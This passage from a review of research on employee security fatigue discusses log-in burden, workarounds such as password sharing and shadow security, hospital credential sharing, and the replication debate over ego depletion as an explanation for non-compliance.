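The researchers also used the keystroke-level model to estimate how long a log-in should take. It divides a task into small actions, such as pressing a key, moving the mouse or recalling a word, and gives each a standard time for a practised user. With the model's usual values, pointing at the password box takes 1.1 seconds, returning the hand to the keyboard takes 0.4, and preparing mentally takes 1.35. Typing 12 random characters at half a second each takes 6 more, which brings the total to 8.85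 seconds.

Logging in to a web email account took an estimated 14.8 seconds in a model built by hand by a researcher and 13.2 seconds in one built by a program. With a password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in, the estimates fell to 5.7 and 4.6 seconds. Sasse and colleagues give somewhat lower figures in the conference paper, about 10 seconds without a password manager and 4 with one.

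At 14 seconds each, 23 log-ins would take less than five and a half minutes a day, and a password manager would save about three and a half of them. That alone seems too little to explain how strongly people felt, but the model's total excludes time lost to mistakes and the time people need to get back into their work after logging in. One participant described leaving the computer to fetch a security token, a small device that displays a new code every minute, and meeting a colleague in the hallway. By the time the participant had logged in, the idea for a message had become fuzzy. If one log-in in ten broke someone's concentration for five minutes, the loss would average more than 11 minutes a day, about twice the time spent logging in.

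Sasse and colleagues argue that a password manager also makes it easier to resume work, because the user does not have to recall a password mid-thought. This is reasonable, but the model measured only the seconds saved. The evidence that log-ins break concentration comes from the interviews and from laboratory research on task switching.

### How the staff coped

Some participants tried to reduce the work of logging in. They used one password for several systems, or kept part of it fixed and changed the rest when it expired. If one password expired after 30 days and another after 90, they changed both every 30 days to keep them the same. Sixteen of the 23 participants wrote down passwords on paper or in a file, which NIST allowed if they kept the passwords safe.

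Participants also rearranged their primary tasks. A common strategy was batching, or saving up several jobs that needed the same system and doing them after a single log-in. This reduced the number of log-ins but delayed the work. One participant who thought of an email to send in the evening would often leave it until the next day because a single message was not worth fetching the token and logging in. Another, when expecting an urgent request at home, would connect to NIST's network well in advance because connecting and installing the required updates could take half an hour.

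Others avoided logging in. Two gave up their NIST laptops because of the disk-encryption log-in, and another had never wanted one because it would have meant logging in twice. When employees travelled without a laptop, their colleagues could wait days for a reply. Some worked from home less, and two avoided travel. To stop the system from logging them out, people moved the mouse or kept checking for new mail. One knew of a five-dollar device that imitated mouse movements, but preferred not to "beat the system".

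According to Sasse and colleagues, participants also did not pursue some innovative ideas because of "the battle with security" they would have involved. One had stopped looking for software projects with people at other institutions because security restrictions made it so hard to transfer software between organisations. The study did not measure what NIST lost as a result, and the researcher may have had other reasons too. A security department would have no record of the loss, because deciding not to start a project doesn't break any rule.

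Many of these strategies broke no rule, so they were not workarounds. Steves and colleagues concluded that participants cared too much about NIST's security to compromise it deliberately and gave up productivity instead. That conclusion needs some caution because the participants were volunteers describing their own conduct in a study run partly by their employer, and some worried that the IT department would ban their coping strategies if it found out. Several also reused passwords even though they had been taught not to during induction training. But the study shows that fatigue can reduce the work people do as well as their compliance, and that computing experts can experience it too.

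### Tired of the employer's policies

Participants in the diary study were tired mainly of logging in. *When enough is enough* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2021) studies fatigue with an organisation's security policies as a whole. It defines this fatigue as a "socio-emotional state" in which a person is tired of and disillusioned with those policies and the related procedures. Disillusionment goes beyond tiredness, since a person can be tired of a rule and still think it sensible.

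The researchers interviewed 38 business and IT professionals and developed seven propositions about what causes security fatigue and how it affects compliance. The causes they discuss include complicated requirements, complicated policies and frequent communication about security, which can wear people down until they behave less securely, according to a summary in Cyber Ways Podcast's *Security Fatigue with Dr. John D'Arcy* (2022). A company that responds to poor compliance with a longer policy and a monthly reminder could therefore make compliance worse.

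Cram and colleagues' 38 interviews gave them better evidence about workplaces than Stanton and colleagues had, but the propositions they drew from those interviews are still hypotheses. Someone who dislikes a policy may call it tiring and also break it, without the tiredness causing the violation. To tell whether fatigue causes violations, researchers would have to follow people over time or change the demands on them.

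Reeves, Delfabbro and Calic (2021) proposed a four-component model of cybersecurity fatigue in *Encouraging Employee Engagement With Cybersecurity*, a review of earlier research. They distinguish two sources of fatigue, advice (such as training) and actions (such as forced password changes). Each can affect a person's attitude, for example by convincing them that security is unimportant, or their thinking, for example by letting careless habits form. Combining the two sources with the two effects gives the four components:

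| Source | Effect on attitude | Effect on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | After a fifth course on phishing, an employee decides that the subject is exaggerated | She clicks through the sixth course without reading it |
| Actions | After repeated password changes, she decides that the rule is pointless | She adds 1 to the old password without considering whether it is safe |

The examples in the table are invented, but they show why the distinction is useful. Cancelling the sixth course would not affect the password changes. An employee who thinks a rule is pointless also needs a different response from one who follows it carelessly.

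### How the budget and fatigue differ

The compliance budget describes how a person decides whether to follow a rule, whereas fatigue is a state of mind that may change how they weigh the rule's burdens and benefits or stop them from weighing them at all. The two can operate together. Steves and colleagues argue that frustrating log-ins make later ones seem more burdensome, which uses up the compliance budget faster and adds to the fatigue.

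Both ideas predict that people will comply less after many demands, that a demand from one system can affect compliance with another, and that removing useless demands will help. An employee who breaks a rule late on a busy day is therefore evidence for neither idea over the other. Their predictions differ in other situations:

| Situation | Compliance budget | Security fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| The person has rested | Compliance recovers if the load has returned to zero | Tiredness passes, but disillusionment remains |
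| The rule protects something more valuable | Compliance rises | Compliance changes little if the person has stopped weighing benefits |
| The employer explains the rule better | Compliance rises if the explanation is convincing | Compliance may fall if the explanation is one more demand |

Daniel's load returned to zero overnight, so under the compliance budget he would encrypt a file again at 09:30 the next morning, because the benefit he saw (5) plus the expected sanction (1) exceeded the weighted cost (4.4). Stanton and colleagues, however, say fatigue reinforces people's belief that security advice brings them little benefit. If months of weariness had reduced the benefit Daniel saw from 5 to 3, the total would be only 4, and he would refuse at 09:30 even though his load had returned to zero.

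The timing of violations could therefore help distinguish the two ideas. If violations increased during the day and fell again by morning, that would suggest a compliance budget, or at least short-term tiredness. Disillusionment would be a better fit if they were just as common on Monday morning, although that pattern would also fit an employee who had never thought the rule worthwhile. The diary study cannot show which pattern occurs, because it covered only one day and recorded log-ins, not decisions about whether to comply.

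Suppose the 16:30 file contained a customer's medical records and Daniel valued its protection at 8. With the expected sanction, the total would be 9, more than the afternoon's weighted cost of 7.6, so under the compliance budget he would encrypt the file despite the long day. If he were so fatigued that he sent every file the same way, he would not consider what was in this one. That would be a serious problem for an employer that relied on staff to take extra care with its most sensitive files, and telling staff how sensitive the files were might not solve it.

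The two ideas also lead to different advice about communication. Steves and colleagues thought explaining the reasons for security could enlarge the compliance budget, and that NIST's training had probably made its staff more tolerant. If Cram and colleagues are right, more communication can add to the fatigue. Both could be true, because one clear explanation may persuade someone whom a monthly reminder would only annoy. But employees who believe nothing they do will make a difference are unlikely to read either, so for them an employer would probably do better to remove a demand than to explain it.

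## What do staff do instead of complying, and how often?

Daniel still has to get the file to the assessor, whether he has passed his compliance threshold or is just sick of security. His employer has reason to care how he does it, because some workarounds expose more data than others. If he emails the file unencrypted, he exposes one customer's details, whereas an employee who lends a colleague her password exposes everything she can open.

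Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed 126 employees of the large energy company in the United States and Britain, and later surveyed 1,256. Most of the interviewees described breaking rules in their day-to-day work. Such research depends on employees being willing to admit this, and the company encouraged its staff to take part and publicly promised that there would be no reprisals.

### Too costly, apparently pointless or impossible

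Kirlappos and colleagues sorted the violations into three situations. In the most familiar one, employees could comply but found it too burdensome. Half of them shared passwords so colleagues could get into a system quickly, because getting the permissions changed "would take ages". They expected their colleagues to do the same for them, and some managers described the practice as common and acceptable. For similar reasons, 53% had used their own unencrypted memory sticks to pass on data they considered sensitive.

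In the second situation, employees could comply but saw little point, often because they misjudged the risk. They rarely considered that a personal memory stick could bring malware into the company. Some kept sensitive files on their laptops and thought the files were safe because nobody could log in without the Windows password. That password does not encrypt the disk, so a thief can still read the files by connecting the disk to another machine.

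In the third situation, employees had no workable way to comply. Besides those whose encrypted memory sticks were too small, some had more passwords than they could remember, so they kept a list on their laptop or carried one with them. Most knew this increased the risk, but they blamed the company for failing to provide a system that worked. They also believed the company would rather they broke a rule than stopped working, and managers who took the survey gave similar answers.

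The compliance budget explains the first situation best. In the inequality used for Daniel, employees in that situation have a high C. Those who see no point in a rule have a low B, which may be unrelated to how many demands they have already met. The inequality does not apply to an employee whose file will not fit on the stick, because she cannot comply however much tolerance she has left. Fewer password changes would not help her, since she needs a bigger stick.

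It is unclear how many people the 53% represents, because the researchers analysed all the interviews for problems with access to systems but took their other results from a subset whose size they did not give. The 50% figure for passwords looks high beside a later count. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, who appear to have used the same interviews for their 2014 paper, found that 13 of 118 employees (11%) mentioned using a colleague's account because their own access was slow to arrive. The counts may measure different things, since half the staff could have lent or borrowed a password at some time even if far fewer described borrowing one for that reason. Anyone who quotes the 50% should probably mention the 11% as well.

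### Choosing between four workarounds

In the survey, Kirlappos and colleagues gave employees dilemmas taken from the interviews, each with four options they classed as non-compliant. Employees ranked the options by how likely they would be to choose them and rated how severely each would breach policy.

In one dilemma, Jessica's, the most popular choice was emailing the whole archive to the team, at 32.6%. The same respondents rated this option 4 out of 5 for severity, the second most serious on the list. They knew it was risky, so a lecture on the risk would have told them little.

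However, the email was only 7.6 percentage points above the 25% that each of the four options would have received if people had picked at random. That gap is too large to be luck in a sample of this size, but about two-thirds of respondents still put something else first. Respondents also couldn't choose to wait for the permissions, so the survey shows which workaround employees prefer once they have decided to use one, but not how many would have waited.

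Another dilemma involved an employee without an encrypted memory stick. The most popular answer was to borrow one from a colleague, but using an unencrypted stick came less than one percentage point behind. When the researchers asked what people would do if they saw a colleague or visitor clearly breaking a rule, the most common answer was to report it without stepping in. Kirlappos and colleagues interpreted this as passivity, which seems harsh, since many employers ask their staff to respond this way.

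*Productive Security* (Beautement, Becker and colleagues, 2016) developed this kind of survey into a general method, and the company that took part used the results to set policy. *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) analysed 608 responses from a large company and classified each person by attitude to security policy and by type of behaviour, such as "Individualist" or "Hierarchist". The mix varied greatly between divisions, so a single company-wide percentage can hide departments that behave very differently.

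Classifying people by the options they pick is only useful if the options mean what the researchers think they mean. Becker, Parkin and Sasse, in *Measuring the Success of Context-Aware Security Behaviour Surveys*, checked this with the comments that respondents had added to their answers. Two people coded 516 comments from one organisation and 195 from another. The researchers then measured how well the two coders agreed, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

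α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the coders agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Most values were above 0.7, so the coders disagreed less than 30% as much as they would have by coding at random. Even so, the researchers concluded that some of their classifications were questionable. Respondents found the scenarios in the second survey more appropriate to their organisation than those in the first, and alpha rose by 0.15 on the reliable questions.

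This check compares people's choices with what they wrote about them, so it cannot show whether they would do the same thing at work with a real deadline. *Asking for a Friend*, which compares survey answers with measured behaviour, lists several known weaknesses of self-reports. For example, people find it hard to predict their own behaviour, and they adjust their answers to suit the audience they imagine.

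### Shadow security

Someone who breaks a rule may still try to keep the information safe. An employee with too many passwords might write them down, which the policy forbids, but keep the list in a locked drawer. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse called such home-made precautions "shadow security". Earlier researchers had generally treated compliance as a yes-or-no decision, which would put this employee in the same category as one who stuck the list on her screen.

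Nearly all the 118 employees in the 2014 interviews said they took steps to protect information, but many also described ways of getting round the official system:

| What employees described | Number out of 118 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using practices the company had not prescribed when security blocked a task | 43 | 36% |
| Devising their own solution because IT support or access was slow | 38 | 32% |
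| Writing down passwords for systems they rarely used, and protecting the list | 37 | 31% |
| Improvising when they could not get information they needed in time | 28 | 24% |
| Keeping copies of files on their own computer because the remote connection was poor | 12 | 10% |

The 13 people who used a colleague's account are among the 38 in the second row. The rows can overlap, so adding them up does not give the total number of rule-breakers.

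Some of these practices had become part of the job. One employee said the first trick anyone taught him was to get a blocked file past the email filter by asking the sender to change the file's extension. The filter would presumably also let through a malicious file with a false extension. Another employee carried two company laptops, one unlocked so that he could install technical software and one locked for everyday work.

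The figures in the table are probably too low, because employees in these interviews had reason to play down their violations. People often give researchers the answers they think the researchers want, and Abels, Smith and Ortloff (2025) are particularly concerned about this with sensitive subjects such as security habits. The interviewers also asked only about people's experience of the company's policies and did not encourage confessions, so some employees may have used a workaround without mentioning it.

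### Rules made by teams and their managers

Employees got much of their security practice from their own team. Sixty-two said the company did not communicate adequately about security, and 57 said they worked out what its messages meant by talking with their manager or colleagues. Twenty-nine said managers decided who could see which data, yet the three managers interviewed had received no security training. One of them, who was responsible for financial data, decided for himself what was appropriate. Another interviewee described the result as "not policy, my own best practice".

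Twenty employees said their colleagues' reminders or reactions made them behave more securely. In one team, if someone left a computer unlocked, a colleague would swap the mouse buttons and turn the display upside down. In another, someone gave a workshop on choosing passwords.

Home-made rules still often protect less well than their makers believe, because they cover only the dangers those people know about. The employees who wiped their unencrypted sticks, for example, had not thought of recovery software. A manager can see how the team uses its data but not how an attacker might reach it through another department. New employees learn the team's habits as the correct way to work, and may resist when the security department tries to change those habits.

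The security department may also never hear about these habits. Eight employees said that nobody seemed to act on the problems they reported. One had complained that a contractor received a laptop that still held a director's files. If complaints achieve nothing, employees have little reason to ask for an official solution before inventing their own.

The home-made solution may not last, either. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse suggest that someone who has to travel with two laptops may quickly use up his compliance budget and start taking only the one with the widest access, replacing his careful arrangement with an ordinary violation.

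The researchers judged these practices from employees' descriptions. They did not test the practices or compare breach rates between teams with different habits, so they could not say how much weaker the employees' own measures were. Some may be an improvement. For example, a list of strong passwords in a locked drawer is probably safer than one weak password for every system.

### Ten working days of violations

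A team can correct someone who forgets to lock a screen, but nobody does this for an employee working alone at home. *Beyond the Office Walls*, by Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub, has since extended the research on shadow security to remote work. The most useful evidence on frequency comes from a diary study during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Posey and Shoss (2022) report in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*. More than 330 remote employees from many industries recorded their stress and their compliance with security policies every day for two working weeks.

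Over those ten days, 67% of participants failed to comply fully at least once, and on average they failed in one task out of 20. Daily reports depend less on memory than an interview about the past year does. They also cover a fixed period, so they show how often people failed to comply, whereas an interviewee who says he shares passwords may do it every morning or may have done it once, years ago.

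Together, the two figures suggest that violations were unevenly spread. Suppose that everyone carried out five tasks a day, or 50 in all, and had a 5% chance of breaking a rule in each. The share of people with at least one violation would then be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92, or 92%

The actual share of participants who reported breaking a rule was 67%. The figure of five tasks a day is an assumption, but any higher figure would widen the gap between the expected share and the actual one. Probably either some people broke rules repeatedly while others hardly ever did, or violations came in bursts on bad days. If the third of participants who reported no violations did as many tasks as everyone else, the other two-thirds broke a rule in about one of every 13 tasks.

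Posey and Shoss also asked participants why they had knowingly broken rules. Three reasons accounted for 85% of cases: doing their own job better, getting something they needed, and helping others with their work. About 18% of violations were meant to help a colleague. Participants admitted to wanting to cause harm in only 3% of cases, from which Posey and Shoss calculate that non-malicious violations were 28 times as common as malicious ones.

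That ratio could easily be wrong, because employees who want to damage the company have good reason to leave that out of a diary. If the true share were 6% instead of 3%, the ratio would fall by half. Employees may also overreport helping a colleague because it is a flattering reason to give. But even if the ratio were off severalfold, most deliberate violations would still be workarounds, so the study supports the view that people usually break security rules to get work done.

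People were also more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stress. This compares each person with themselves on other days, so it doesn't simply show that anxious employees are more careless. Employees said that family demands, fear of losing their jobs and the security rules themselves caused them stress.

The full statistical analysis of 333 participants examined these sources separately. When security competed with a person's work more than it usually did, that person's violations tended to increase afterwards. Worry about monitoring had a weaker effect, of borderline statistical significance. Family demands were associated with more violations in the main analysis but fewer in an alternative one.

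The finding about security demands matches what the compliance budget predicts, because it links changes in a person's load to changes in the same person's behaviour. However, urgent deadlines could produce the same pattern, just as a deadline could explain Daniel's afternoon. The participants were also working from home during a pandemic, when stress and the opportunity to break rules unseen may both have been unusually high.

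Participants could report only the violations they noticed, so the study provides little evidence about violations caused by mistakes or ignorance. People may also misreport the violations they do notice. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared 122 people's survey answers with records of their behaviour over six weeks, and found that the two were related for only a relatively small number of behaviours. A daily diary should be more accurate than a single survey, but nobody checked these diaries against the employers' records.

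### Workarounds in hospitals

Staff in NIST's diary study often postponed work to avoid logging in, but a nurse cannot postpone a patient's care until the next day. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, followed clinicians as they worked, and consulted 19 security and IT specialists. Observation let them see habits so ordinary that staff might not have thought to mention them in interviews.

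Whole hospital units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the device. Some emergency supply rooms had locked doors with the code written on them, because nobody wanted a colleague locked out while a patient needed the supplies. At one hospital, sensors logged people out when they walked away from a computer, so clinicians put styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior team member had the job of pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the computers from locking.

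The security measures that staff worked around could severely disrupt their work. One physician's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. That would be about 90 log-ins, or one every nine minutes. His estimate is possible but may be too high, since NIST's staff tended to overestimate how often they logged in. At another hospital, nurses could not log in if they were already logged in elsewhere. If a nurse discovered that she was still logged in elsewhere after she had dressed for surgery, she had to take off her sterile gown or shout for a colleague to log her out.

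Compliance was sometimes impossible, as it had been for some employees of the energy company. One hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on every death certificate, but the scanner worked for only one doctor. That doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients.

These workarounds can harm patients too. Koppel and colleagues had previously documented doctors who ordered drugs for the wrong patient because someone else's record was still open on the screen. In another case, a hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports. A clinician who covers the sensor so that a computer never locks may save time for one patient but endanger the next, and so is not simply choosing health over data protection.

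Koppel and colleagues describe workarounds as the norm in healthcare but give no frequencies. They collected examples from many hospitals and from medical discussion lists, so the length of their list does not show how many workarounds a typical hospital would have.

For *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed 299 medical staff and students in an anonymous online questionnaire in Hebrew. Of these, 220 (73.6%) said that a colleague had given them a log-in at some time. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) said so, compared with 57.5% of the nurses. The 171 people who estimated how many log-ins they had received reported an average of 4.75.

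Many had no account of their own. Among the interns, 83% said one reason was that they had to use the system for their duties but had not received an account. Students and junior doctors often move between departments, sometimes every week, and registration is slow. Nurses' duties are easier to define in advance, which may be why their own accounts more often let them do what they needed. Security fatigue would not explain this pattern unless interns were much more fatigued than nurses.

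The 73.6% is not a reliable estimate for medical staff in general. Hassidim and colleagues recruited people they worked with and members of Facebook groups, and estimated that about 2,500 people saw the invitation. The share among those 2,500 could be anywhere from about 9%, if nobody who ignored the invitation had ever used a colleague's log-in, to about 97%, if all of them had. The question also covered a person's whole career, so the figure cannot be compared directly with Posey and Shoss's 67% over ten days.

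The answers researchers get may depend as much on how they ask as on whom they ask. In the hospital interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most people denied sharing log-ins. The researchers did not see anyone do it either, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. Sharing may have been rare there, or the people who did it may not have admitted it. Hassidim and colleagues asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared a log-in with them, because they expected people to admit this more readily than sharing their own.

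## Does tolerance for security effort really run out?

The remote workers in Posey and Shoss's diary study tended to break more rules after security had interfered with their work more than usual. That suggests people have a limited tolerance for security, but writers on the subject often treat three different claims about this limit as one.

The weakest claim is that the burden of security rules adds up, so following one rule makes people less willing to follow another. A stronger claim is that compliance falls sharply once the burden passes a threshold. The strongest is that security demands deplete a mental resource until people can no longer comply. The burden could add up without a threshold or depletion. For example, Daniel might still be able to encrypt a file at 16:30 but think it too much to ask after the day he has had, and his willingness might have declined gradually since breakfast.

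Brian Stanton, who led the NIST interviews, described both a threshold and depletion when he told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that past a certain threshold "you don't have any more capacity to deal with things". *Security fatigue: a case study of data specialists* also describes compliance as a finite resource and assumes that people have tolerance thresholds. But interviews can't easily distinguish people who have run out of capacity from people who are no longer willing to make the effort, since both will say that they can't face another password.

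### What the surveys measure

Malik, Goel and Sinha (2026), in *Security fatigue: manifestation of emotional exhaustion and cynicism by depletion of self-regulation capacity*, argue that stricter password rules, frequent updates and limits on data access cause stress, which over time depletes employees' capacity to regulate their own behaviour. This leads to emotional exhaustion and cynicism about security, which together they call security fatigue. In data from 298 full-time employees, they found that security demands and obstacles to work influenced fatigue, as did employees' resources, including technical support, freedom to make decisions and capacity for self-regulation. Fatigue in turn affected compliance.

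The University at Albany announced the study in March 2026. *'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026) reports that the employees worked in the United States and that fatigue was most likely when security interfered with their main duties. Employees who understood the risks and felt confident about handling security were more likely to comply even when fatigued. The depletion account has difficulty explaining this, because understanding a risk would give an employee a reason to make an effort without increasing her capacity to make it.

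Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining formation and alleviation of information security fatigue by using job demands–resources theory*, found a similar result in a survey of 386 employees of organisations with security policies. Job demands–resources theory holds that job demands wear people out, while resources such as support and self-confidence protect them. Employees with more of these resources were more engaged, less fatigued and less inclined to "opportunistic" security behaviour. Fatigue also had less effect on such behaviour where employers evaluated staff behaviour. If tired employees behave better when someone is checking, they are presumably still able to follow the rules when no one is.

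In *Unraveling the Role of Fatigue in Cybersecurity Behavior*, a paper for the International Conference on Information Systems, Mohsin and Palvia (2024) found that fatigue reduced protective behaviour among professionals outside IT, even where the security culture was strong. This fits the idea that tired people stop weighing the benefits of a rule, since a strong culture should make those benefits look larger.

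Other surveys asked only what people intended to do. Chen, Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Understanding employees' information security–related stress and policy compliance intention*, surveyed 488 employees of Chinese companies and found that fatigue "fully mediated" the relationship between security stress and the intention to comply, meaning that stress had no further detectable relationship with intention once they had allowed for fatigue. But someone who intends to encrypt every file may still not do it late in the working day, and a theory of workarounds has to explain that gap between intention and behaviour.

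Surveys that cover behaviour generally rely on employees' own descriptions of it. Like Cram and colleagues' interviews, they cannot show that fatigue came before the behaviour. Parker reports that disengaged employees had often complied until constant demands wore them down, but someone who has always ignored the rules may also say she is tired of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether more demands lead to more fatigue. *Information security burnout* (2019), a study of 443 people in Vietnam, found that an overload of security tasks increased burnout, but that dealing with challenging requirements reduced it. Simple tasks did not guarantee that people avoided burnout. Mangundu and Mayayise (2023), in *The impact of technostress creators on academics' cybersecurity fatigue in South Africa*, surveyed 210 academics at one university. They expected the extra work and faster pace that technology brings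 to increase fatigue with security, but found the opposite. Complicated technology and technology that intruded on private life were associated with more fatigue.

The South African result concerns work in general more than security tasks, so it does not directly contradict the compliance budget. But together the two surveys suggest that the number of demands is a poor measure of load, because an employee may find ten steps that make sense to her less of a burden than three that seem pointless.

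*Security Burnout Dilemma* (Kim and Marett, 2024) supports this with an experiment that varied whether security demands were high or low and whether participants had many or few resources to meet them. Demands could increase feelings of burnout, particularly when the policies seemed inappropriate. Because the researchers set the demands, this is better evidence of cause than a survey. However, the experiment measured feelings and intentions, so it does not show that a burdensome password rule makes anyone less likely to encrypt a file.

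### Why a threshold is hard to find

The surveys offer little evidence about a threshold, partly because of how researchers analyse them. Chen and colleagues, like Mangundu and Mayayise, used a technique that, in its usual form, fits straight lines to the data. This means assuming that one more point of fatigue has the same effect on someone who is fresh as on someone who is nearly out of patience, so a sharp drop in compliance at a threshold would only make the line steeper.

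Averages can also hide individual thresholds. Suppose ten employees each comply fully until they reach a personal limit and then stop altogether. One stops after one demand, another after two, and so on up to ten. The group's compliance falls steadily, by ten percentage points with each additional demand, even though every employee has a sharp threshold. A group's compliance can also drop suddenly when nobody in it has a threshold. For example, if the whole office has a deadline at five o'clock, compliance may collapse at four.

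To find a threshold, researchers would have to observe the same person under several loads. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer, in *Idiographic Approach to Fatigue in Cybersecurity Behavior*, note that research on fatigue has increasingly compared different people at one moment, and they plan to follow individuals over time. If there is a threshold, managers could add rules with little harm until they got close to the limit, and one rule too many would then do great damage, whereas a gradual decline in willingness would mean that every rule does a little damage.

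### Ego depletion and its replications

The claim about a mental resource has been tested far more rigorously than the other two, though mostly outside security research. It comes from the theory of ego depletion, introduced by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in 1998, which predicts that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next. Security researchers have borrowed the idea directly. For example, *Weary of Watching Out?* (Olt and Mesbah, 2019) uses it to explain why people who receive many security messages become too exhausted to act on them.

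In the usual experiment, half the participants begin with a task that requires self-control and half with an easier version, and then everyone does the same second task. If the first group does worse on the second task, researchers count this as depletion. They measure the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A 2010 review of published experiments estimated the effect at d = 0.62. With an effect that size, about 73% of the participants given the easier task would outperform the average participant given the harder one, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

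Journals prefer positive results, so published experiments can give a misleading picture. Later reviews that corrected for this concluded that the ego-depletion effect was negligible, according to *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*. For *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger and colleagues (2016) instead had 23 laboratories run the same experiment, with 2,141 participants in total and the outcome to be published whatever it was. The effect was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which is consistent with no effect, whereas the original experiment had reported d = 0.69.

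Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading depletion researcher, objected that the task might not deplete people. Discover reported that they called it foolish to base a large replication on new and mostly untested procedures, though Baumeister admitted that he had recommended this one. Vohs then helped lead a second replication. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories chose those they thought most effective and practical.

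*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In 20 of the laboratories, participants crossed out every letter e on a page. Half then did the same on a second page, while the others had to follow a fiddly new rule about neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, two of which were impossible, and the researchers recorded how long they kept trying and how many attempts they made. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid any word containing the letters A or N. They then answered questions that required careful estimates, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

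The overall effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The researchers calculated that the data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.3. They excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at d = 0.08.

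Participants rated the demanding tasks 4.52 out of 7 for effort and difficulty, compared with 2.59 for the easy versions. Writing without the letters A or N felt much more effortful than the easy version, yet its effect on the later questions was d = 0.01. The complicated letter-crossing rule felt only moderately harder than its easy version, but people who had followed it gave up on the puzzles slightly sooner (d = 0.15). The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things afterwards. Still, if effort drained a store, the writing task should have had the larger later effect.

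### What the defenders reply

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that most failed replications did not deplete their participants and so never tested the theory. This objection applies only partly to the study by Vohs and colleagues, because its harder tasks did make people more tired, though not by much. Average fatigue was 3.29 out of 7 after the demanding versions and 2.89 after the easy ones. A few minutes of awkward writing may not be enough to exhaust a student. In an exploratory analysis, the depletion effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue.

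Longer tasks do seem to produce a larger ego depletion effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required them to suppress the urge to look at something that appeared on a screen. Participants then had to respond quickly to some signals and not respond to others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people in several countries, the effect was between d = 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between samples. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), an earlier study with 1,775 people at 12 laboratories, had found a statistically significant effect of only d = 0.10.

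Baumeister thinks the new result settles the matter in his favour. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist whose own laboratory had found no depletion effect, accepts the result but thinks it looks like ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that the original theory concerned a special resource that a few minutes of self-control could drain, whereas the new effect takes more than half an hour of intense concentration. In his view, the many older findings that relied on brief tasks remain unsupported.

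That distinction matters because most security demands in a working day are brief. Dang and colleagues' experiment does not imply that the 23 or so short log-ins in a NIST employee's day are as tiring as 40 minutes of unbroken effort. The physician who kept having to log back in to his dictation system might have been more likely to tire this way, but his log-ins were also spread over a whole shift.

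Other recent work also counts against depletion. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reports an experiment that found no evidence of it. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of decision fatigue, the mechanism NIST's researchers had used to explain security fatigue. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. For part of the day, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside others who have just arrived. Calls go to whoever is free, so tired and fresh nurses receive much the same mix of patients.

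If decision fatigue were real, the tired nurses should have chosen their most common rating more often, or rated calls as more urgent to be safe. They did neither, and the researchers found the same when they compared calls before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

This also weakens some field evidence that both Baumeister and Inzlicht cite, such as the finding that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. Patients who come late may differ from those who come early, and researchers searching hospital records after the fact can find many patterns that resemble fatigue. Andersson and colleagues, by contrast, committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. But the nurses they studied were doing their primary task, with a patient on the phone, and might have taken less trouble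 over a password.

### Unable or unwilling

Depletion theory has changed under this pressure. It originally held that people fail at self-control because a limited resource has run low. But experiments showed that depleted people performed well again if offered a good enough incentive, so Baumeister concluded that they had been saving their remaining energy, not running out of it. Baumeister and colleagues (2024), in *Self-control and limited willpower*, describe conservation as a refinement of the theory and regard the replicability of the depletion effect as well established. The refinement makes the theory much less useful for explaining security fatigue, because if a person who is saving energy can still spend it when there is reason to, she can comply and is choosing not to.

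Incentives may even matter more than earlier effort. In *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025) gave 172 people either a depleting or an easier task, offered some of them a reward for the next task, and estimated their mental effort from changes in blood pressure. The depleting task felt depleting and raised blood pressure, as intended. On the second task, all the groups performed equally well, and their effort depended only on the incentive.

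The evidence on incentives suggests that an employee at the end of a long day would still make the effort to follow a security rule if she saw enough reason to. Security fatigue therefore shouldn't be understood as having no effort left. A security department that understood it that way would expect her to fail at the next rule, however important it was, and would try to give her rest.
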